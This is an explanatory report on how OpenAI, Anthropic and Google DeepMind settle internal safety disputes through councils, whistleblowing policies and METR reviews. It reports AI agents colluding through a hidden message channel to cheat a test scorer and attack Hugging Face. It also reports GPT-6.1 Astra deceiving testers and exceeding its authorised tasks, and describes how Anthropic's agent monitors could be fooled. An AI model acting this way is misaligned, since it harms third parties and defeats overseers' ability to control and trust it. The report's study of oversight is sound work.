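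On paper these councils have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises, because a release needs their approval. But the 2025 text did not specify which council decides a given case, what happens if two of them disagree, or whether a more senior executive can overrule them. It also did not require anyone to record a dissenting view or send it to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A council of executives may also be more like OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions there, than like an independent safety panel.

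| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (February 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case? | Staff | Internal experts | Staff |
| Who reviews it? | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, by commenting | One or more councils |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A council |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | Board and Trust must approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk | Not stated |
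| Must anyone record dissent? | No, only the group's decision and reasoning | Staff comments go with the report | No stated duty |
| Does dissent reach the board? | Only if the board asks or leaders pass it on | Yes, normally after the decision | Not stated |

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

The best-known dispute over an OpenAI assessment began with GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024. OpenAI's framework at the time rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and the company could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished.

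A member of the Preparedness team, whom the newspaper did not name, said the week was long enough to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that an analysis after GPT-4o's launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI's system card, published in August, had rated persuasion as medium, only just above low, which the rules allowed. Without access to the later analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether the sources were right, or whether the two assessments relied on different tests.

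The complaint was about the time allowed for testing, and neither newspaper reported that executives had overruled an objection from the Safety Advisory Group. If leaders set a launch date before the tests begin, they can follow the procedure exactly and still leave assessors with too little evidence to support an objection. The board committee could not have helped, because OpenAI announced it only after the launch.

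In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. The subject returned in the Frontier Governance Framework as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Staff who believed that a new model was too persuasive would now have no firm threshold to cite.

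### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra and announced this the next day. It was following a cautious rule in its Frontier Governance Framework, under which the company has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not show otherwise. A rule like this settles some disagreements in advance, because an assessor who thinks Astra is Critical and one who thinks the evidence is inconclusive can both accept the stronger precautions.

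The firm rating on September 1 left less room for compromise, and the decision on safeguards left even less. For models at the High level, one below Critical, the framework gives pages of examples of suitable safeguards and how to test them, but it has no such list for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18, 2026, it was still promising to do so. When it declared two weeks later that Astra's protections were sufficient, it had no published Critical standard to compare them with, so it had to work out what the standard required while deciding whether Astra met it.

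Members of the Safety Advisory Group who thought the safeguards too weak or excessive would have had no agreed list to point to. OpenAI may well have set a demanding standard internally, since it delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks to strengthen protections.

OpenAI also had more options than releasing the model or shelving it. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend different conditions for a release, and Astra's release was heavily restricted. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company at first limited the model to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities. A smaller group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber abilities. A phased release can be a good compromise between people who disagree about a risk, because the first phase may produce evidence that changes somebody's mind. But if the later phases follow automatically,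 it can also let a company avoid answering the objection.

We know very little about who disagreed. OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 use "we" throughout, and none of them mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee or a dissenting opinion. Employees told Mills about arguments over the newest models, so it would be surprising if everyone had agreed about this one. But no public evidence shows how the Safety Advisory Group divided, whether the chief executive followed its advice, or whether the board committee saw the case before the release.

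### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks after the announcement about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI decided not to release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on September 28.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

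The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If a user asks a model to repair a broken website and the repair needs a password, the model could stop and ask, or it could persist and look for another way in, which may be what the user hoped for or may be a break-in. Product and safety staff could easily disagree about how often a model should stop.

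Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published a numerical bar for this kind of behaviour. The Preparedness Framework lists good alignment as one argument that a model's safeguards are adequate, and leaves staff to choose how to measure it and what result is good enough. So we do not know whether GPT-6.1 Astra clearly missed a threshold staff had set in advance, or came close enough that people had to argue about it.

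The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch because of alignment tests. It is weaker evidence that dissenters can change a decision there, because there may have been no dissenters. The assessors may all have wanted to hold the model back, or a worried minority may have persuaded the rest. The group may also have been content to release it, and the executives more cautious. The reports name Jain as the person who explained the decision, but do not establish who made it.

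### Should a safety team have a veto?

Some people conclude that a safety team needs a veto, because commercial pressure can distort executives' judgement. If the team can only advise, executives can launch despite its objections. A veto would also give the team some control over the timetable. In the GPT-4o case, a team with a veto could have insisted on a second week of testing.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that somebody has to weigh all the evidence, and that a safety team sees only part of it. A delay may deprive hospitals and banks of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. An expert on biological weapons is not especially qualified to judge that loss, while a chief executive has to answer to the board for the whole decision. Safety staff may also block too many releases, because people would blame them for a disaster they had allowed, but hardly anyone would notice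 the benefits lost when they wrongly stopped a release.

In a hypothetical set of 100 planned releases, 10 would be dangerous. The executives, judging alone, would stop 6 of the dangerous releases and 9 of the 90 safe ones. The safety team is more cautious and would stop 8 of the dangerous releases and 18 of the safe ones. If the team has a veto, either group can stop a release. Assuming the two groups make their mistakes independently, dangerous releases would then fall from 4 to about 1, while needless delays would rise from 9 to about 25. The veto adds roughly five needless delays for every dangerous release it prevents. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, but not if it would cause a few days of embarrassment.

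The calculation overstates the case for a veto in one respect, because real executives read the team's advice before deciding. If they take it seriously, they may stop most of the dangerous releases with fewer needless delays. The accountability argument rests on this possibility, which requires that executives hear the real objections and that someone above them can find out if they ignored them. Holding executives responsible afterwards also does little good if the harm is irreversible.

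A veto for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would achieve little if its members were unwilling to use it. OpenAI's leaders choose those members each year. Members who wanted another term might hesitate to block a decision, and leaders who could no longer overrule the group would have a stronger reason to appoint people who rarely object. A veto would also leave disagreements within the group unresolved. If the chair decided when to use it, three dissenters in a group of seven would have no more say than before.

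OpenAI already lets staff stop some work before a disagreement is settled. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they still disagree by then, the work stops. This is easier to accept for a training run than for a product launch, because a short pause in training does relatively little harm and nobody outside the company is waiting for the result.

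A company could adapt the idea by letting the safety team delay a release but not forbid one. If the team, or a minority of a certain size, objected in writing, the executives could go ahead only after the board committee had read the objection and approved the release. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and the Trust for decisions based on marginal risk, so the procedure would not be completely new. It would take some days, and a determined minority could use it to slow down every launch. Directors would also have to judge a technical dispute, and few of them are experts. They would need to question the dissenters themselves, because a chief executive who has already rejected an objection is unlikely to present it well.

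## Internal channels for raising concerns

An employee whose objection has failed in the normal review can try another channel inside the company. Large employers usually have a hotline or compliance office, but they set it up mainly for reports of fraud, harassment and other wrongdoing, and an evaluator who thinks a risk estimate is too low usually has no wrongdoing to report.

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's draft assessment puts the chance that a new model can break into a corporate network without help at 5%. An employee thinks it is nearer 30%, because the testers stopped each attempt after two hours, when the model was often still making progress. The head of testing listens to her but keeps the 5% estimate. Where she can take her concern next depends on the company.

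### OpenAI's two procedures

In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which lets staff report concerns anonymously at any hour, according to its January 12 announcement of a revised policy (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team manages the line and can exchange messages with staff who use it without learning their identities.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns and outside workers, and separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaches of the law or company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's abilities.

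OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives credible allegations to an investigation team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy, then discusses the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days and later hears the outcome, as far as privacy and legal obligations allow. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

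The evaluator's objection would count as an AI safety concern. OpenAI would prefer her to keep discussing it with her colleagues, which is reasonable because they know the details. If that fails, she can take it to Compliance, either openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews it with subject matter experts and may pass it to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. A minority view can therefore reach the board committee without going through the company's leaders. But Compliance may also conclude that the right people were involved in the decision and take the concern no further.

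| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes |
| Who handles the report? | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject matter experts |
| What do they try to establish? | Whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information |
| What are the deadlines? | Acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days | None stated |
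| Which board committee may hear of it? | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| What will the reporter learn? | The outcome, within legal and privacy limits | That the review has ended |
| Can the reporter appeal? | No appeal stated | No appeal stated |

OpenAI specifies that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, so nobody has to determine whether the right number is 5% or 30%. This makes some sense, since compliance officers cannot settle a technical dispute. But it means the evaluator would have a stronger case arguing that the decision-makers never learned about the two-hour limit than that they misjudged its importance. If they knew about the limit and still chose 5%, the reviewers could conclude that the process had worked.

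The review's impartiality depends heavily on which experts Compliance consults. Only a few people at the company may understand network intrusion tests, and some of them probably designed the one in dispute. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases but makes no such promise for safety concerns.

The boundary between the two procedures is also hard to apply. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of company policy on AI safety as misconduct. If a team skipped a required test by mistake, a report would probably get the informal review, whereas a deliberate omission would call for an investigation. The person reporting the omission often won't know whether it was deliberate, because finding that out is the purpose of an investigation.

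### Does anyone owe her a written answer?

OpenAI promises only to tell the evaluator when the review has ended. Compliance is supposed to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so she may learn more, but she has no right to a written answer or the reviewers' reasons. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

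That is true, but the company could explain its decision without persuading her. She might learn that the reviewers had repeated ten of the attempts with a longer limit and the model still failed, which could change her mind. Or their explanation might show that they had misunderstood her, and she could correct them. She would learn neither from a bare notice that the review is over. Written answers would take up busy experts' time, and company lawyers may dislike creating a record of rejected warnings that a court could later read. OpenAI could limit the work by answering in writing only when someone has escalated a concern after discussing it with the responsible team.

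The 2026 policy is still a big improvement for someone in her position. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), "AI safety" covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. Complaints about a launch or a research decision went to the teams responsible for the subject, which could have sent her back to the people she disagreed with. The 2026 policy also explicitly protects anyone who reasonably believes a safety concern needs more attention from retaliation, so she does not have to allege a breach.

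Staff may still hesitate to use the procedure. The policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for ordinary disputes and may spare Compliance many trivial complaints. But a conscientious evaluator could take it as a reason to drop a serious objection, especially if her colleagues had rejected it politely and thoroughly.

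Anonymity may also protect her less than it appears to. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter. But if only three people knew about the two-hour limit, her complaint would narrow the possible reporters to those three. The 2024 policy explicitly barred staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and the 2026 policy has no equivalent sentence.

### Anthropic's channels

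Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI employees and campaigns for better protection, reviewed it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). According to this first assessment, the policy covered only suspected breaches of the scaling policy, while other misconduct fell under unpublished policies. Staff could report anonymously through an outside platform, NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour.

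This arrangement was not very independent. The officer is one of the two people who approve risk assessments, so he could receive a complaint about his own decision. The president might take over such a case, but is also a senior executive. A board committee or an outside investigator would be further removed from the original decision.

Anthropic has since revised the policy, internally in February 2026 and publicly in March. The revision expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An informal inquiry would suit the evaluator well, because she may not know whether a two-hour limit is inconsistent with Anthropic's commitments and could ask without accusing anyone.

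An employee with a concern has other options if nobody broke the policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services. The employee can also comment on the draft risk report.

At Anthropic, the evaluator's comment routinely reaches the executives, whereas at OpenAI, Compliance decides how far to escalate her concern. But OpenAI makes a particular team responsible for tracking her concern and telling her when the review is over. It is less clear that anyone at Anthropic has to reply to a risk report comment or a forum post, let alone in writing.

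### Companies that keep their policies private

Of the six major developers AIWI counted in December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed the first three companies' policies as unpublished.

These companies may have good policies that outsiders cannot see. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asks developers about their whistleblowing policies. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies to OpenAI employees, and someone considering a job at xAI might want to know what would happen if she raised a concern. In a later round, *Indicator Whistleblowing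 policies* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

Microsoft was not among AIWI's six. Its safety framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit, the highest mark among the twelve companies they studied. However, they could not tell whether the auditors would review AI risks or only check compliance with procedures. An auditor might discover that staff had skipped a test, but is less likely to challenge an estimate of 5%.

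An evaluator at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI may well have an internal channel for raising a disagreement. But outsiders do not know whether the channel is open to people who allege no breach, or whether anyone has to answer them. Employees may not know either. AIWI claims to have evidence that many people at AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

Since July 2025, AIWI has been asking developers to publish their policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. Some companies were supportive, but The Information reports that one, which it did not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

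### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's best-practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and also used survey data from the Future of Life Institute. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it was already working on the revision when it received the recommendations, so it is uncertain how much they influenced it.

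AIWI particularly welcomed the larger role for Compliance in OpenAI's policy, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines. It criticised the policy for giving someone who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It was also unsure how independent Compliance is from executives, legal and human resources. The policy text left out several steps that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, although AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might take them in practice. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and sets a demanding standard, but anyone can check most of these points against the policy.

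In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on risk culture, a measure that included speak-up culture, leadership's attitude and staff awareness of risk. Eight companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75%, mainly for building attention to risk into daily work, and xAI and Anthropic scored 50%. Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies on challenge functions, meaning people or bodies that can push back on management's decisions. OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 50%, while seven companies scored 10% or less.

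The study did not include OpenAI among the three companies it singled out for risk culture, even though OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy and xAI had not. This is probably because the researchers graded safety frameworks, and OpenAI keeps most of its rules on raising concerns in a separate document. The scores therefore do not show that xAI would handle an employee's complaint better than OpenAI would.

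Both assessments grade written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. AIWI therefore wants companies to publish how often staff use the channels, how many remain anonymous, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing these statistics. Anthropic had informally shared some usage information during a review with METR and promised to monitor its system through internal and external reviews. AIWI was still waiting to see whether Anthropic would publish results.

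The figures would need careful interpretation. If a company received no reports in a year, its staff might have been content, afraid to report, or unaware of the channel. A rise in the share of anonymous reports would be more informative, because it would suggest that people had become less willing to give their names.

Staff have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75% of those in successful cases in 2021, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, the figures support AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. Trust in internal channels will also depend on how staff interpret particular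 cases. For example, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers dispute OpenAI's claim that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In late September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of the article, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said no new security protocols followed.

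The newspaper saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than recollections alone. The broader claim, that OpenAI dismissed similar questions for months or acted on them too slowly, rests on the accounts of two employees. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster, and said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed.

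The warning looks well founded in hindsight, particularly since OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, and journalists rarely write about the ones about harms that never happened, so one accurate warning is not enough to judge how often OpenAI's staff are right. The case does show that an objection can reach the top of the company and change very little.

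The two employees wrote directly to executives, and the article does not mention whether anyone also used the Integrity Line. If someone had, Compliance would have asked whether the right people were deciding with sufficient information. The executives had the authority to decide and had received the warning, so Compliance could have closed the review, or it could have bypassed them and taken the matter to the board committee. How useful the channel is in such a case depends on whether a compliance officer is willing to reopen a decision that senior executives have already made.

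Taking a concern to the board may not be enough either. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, from November, cites five people who said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and its board, some of them before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. These concerns were mostly about protecting the company's secrets. For example, anybody who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. Some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

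OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". A person familiar with the matter told the reporters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. That was a substantial response, but it came a month after the attack on Hugging Face and years after the first warnings, so the attack probably did more than the warnings to prompt it.

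## Outside evaluators as a second opinion

Compliance officers and directors rarely have the expertise to settle a disputed risk estimate, but an outside evaluator might. The employee who thought a model's chance of breaking into a corporate network was nearer 30% than 5%, for example, could show a reviewer the attempts that testers had stopped after two hours, and the reviewer could repeat them with a longer time limit. If her employer had authorised the conversation, she would not have to leak anything or accuse anyone of misconduct. The new results might support her estimate or her colleagues'.

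How much an outside review helps a dissenter depends on what the company asks the reviewer to do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more useful to a dissenter than a compliance review would be, because METR examines the arguments and forms its own view of the risk.

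### METR's review of the February Risk Report

METR officially began reviewing the section on automated research on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document. The document contained an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and details of the staff survey. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from its earlier review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

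METR reconstructed Anthropic's argument as follows. Automated research could be dangerous in many fields, but Anthropic understands AI research best and uses it as an early proxy for the others. Since the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey. It inferred that the model was not close to fully automating research in any important field, and that the risk of catastrophe was therefore very low.

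METR objected to each step. It thought AI research probably was a good early proxy, but Anthropic had not argued for this. For example, Anthropic could have compared the model with human experts in several fields, or shown that it did badly on simple tests in the others. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. Finally, a model might be dangerous well before it could fully automate research. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

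METR graded these problems as "significant", meaning they create real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. It did not use its most serious grade, "critical". It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first point was enough to establish the second.

### When the argument is weak but the risk is low

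METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report. Anthropic's answers to its questions, which included examples of the model's mistakes, reassured it somewhat, but not enough for it to agree. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating much of a dangerous field of science.

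An example with invented numbers shows how a weak argument can have a correct conclusion. A reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. Everyone in a staff survey then says it can't. The reviewer thinks staff would say this 90% of the time if the model couldn't automate research and 45% of the time if it could, because the question is vague and the ability is hard to judge. The survey therefore lowers the chance only to about 5%. The reviewer then learns that the public has used the model for months and nobody has automated any research with it. If the chance of this is 95% with an incapable model and 5% with a capable one, the probability that the model can automate research falls to about 0.3%. The reviewer can now be fairly confident that the model is safe in this respect, but the survey contributed little to that confidence.

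An employee who had called the survey inadequate could cite METR in support, but could not claim that METR thought the model was dangerous. A colleague who had called the risk very low was right about the risk, although METR had not endorsed the reasoning.

The best evidence also arrived too late to affect the release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR published its review on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Months of uneventful public use can vindicate a decision only in hindsight, so an employee who objected in February that the evidence was inadequate would have had a good point, even though the conclusion held up.

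METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and a draft review in April. It expected Anthropic to correct the report's account of the respondent who had given no direct answer, and to specify that respondents had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic had not yet updated the public report when METR published its review, so METR published two versions, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed these changes. The second version dropped the two complaints but kept METR's main objections to the reasoning, which rewording could not fix.

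Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the review and to veto its publication, but did neither. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published. In future, METR wants the company to be able to make redactions but not to veto publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second case began with an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, AI agents (models working on a task by themselves) must break into a program through a specified flaw, which the test's designers estimate is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.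 They worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because the company invited them back twice. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems directly.

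The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the records covered well over 95% of the relevant messages on the message board. An outside reviewer who accepted the first set could have missed much of what happened.

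There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR warned that the model had made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have lied.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. METR therefore could not say whether the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring were right, although their warning was one of the most important things for an outsider to check.

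METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR said so. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

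A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is partly fair. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and at OpenAI it could do neither. But OpenAI also voluntarily shared a great deal of embarrassing material.

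### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a closer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to systems, documents and staff similar to that of employees who do comparable safety work. The developer should grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. The paper recommends a continuous presence because models and safeguards change so quickly that the findings of a short visit may soon be out of date.

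In the first pilot, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found that changing one setting could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that much of it might go unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The researcher also found that Anthropic was not monitoring subagents, the helpers that an agent can start. The company fixed this in less than a day.

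Despite these findings, METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past Anthropic's monitors. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model's written reasoning. These results could have informed employees who thought the monitoring was poor as well as those who thought the danger was exaggerated.

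Charnock and colleagues recommend conditions for evaluators' independence. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should control the text of their reports and publish them at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it makes the developer look bad, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. An evaluation organisation could keep its evaluators from growing too close to the developer by rotating them or having colleagues who are not based at the developer review their work.

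The paper recommends that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The second step is essential for a dissenter. At Anthropic, for example, the senior employee would probably be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might have approved the disputed assessment.

Oversight bodies can also ask for a second opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

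### Would staff speak openly?

Evaluators need both data and candid accounts from staff, because much of what people know about a safety system never gets written down. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview staff, send them questionnaires and attend their meetings. They also suggest asking alignment researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months, which would help reveal how far the experts disagree.

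However, the terms they recommend protect the evaluators and do not include confidentiality for the staff who answer their questions. Under these terms, evaluators could report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation, but an employee who had confided in them might not have the same protection.

Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may hold back from reviewers because they fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, or expect that nothing will change. OpenAI's dismissal of staff who had worked with METR, whatever the reasons for it, could add to that fear. Employees may also have financial reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. At an AI company, that reward could be a successful launch or a rising valuation. Staff may also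 not know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to talk to a reviewer, and may worry that a court could find the company negligent if a review shows it knew of a danger and did nothing.

Companies can reduce some of these fears. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff believe are anonymous, and strong protection for whistleblowers. Managers should tell staff exactly what they may share. The paper also suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches, but these could backfire, because a team that loses its bonus when a reviewer finds a problem has another reason not to mention it.

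If someone privately tells an outside evaluator about a badly designed test, the evaluator can ask for the records of every test that month, so that the request doesn't reveal who spoke to them. Evaluators could also run staff surveys themselves. If METR had collected the 16 answers about Opus 4.6, respondents would not have had to explain a worrying answer to the colleagues preparing the assessment, and METR could have published the spread of answers without names.

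### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both committed their companies to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has company hardware and office space. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

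The terms are much better for METR than those of its earlier reviews.

| | Risk Report review, March–May | OpenAI investigation, July–August | Anthropic arrangement, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does METR work? | Documents and a shared Slack channel | Six days at OpenAI | Office space and access to internal systems |
| Could the company stop publication? | Yes, through a general veto | It could redact almost all non-public details | No |
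| What could it redact? | Sensitive information | Anything non-public beyond the general scope and terms | Narrowly defined categories |
| What could METR say about redactions? | That they had happened | Whether they mattered, with agreed wording for specific cuts | That it disagrees with them |

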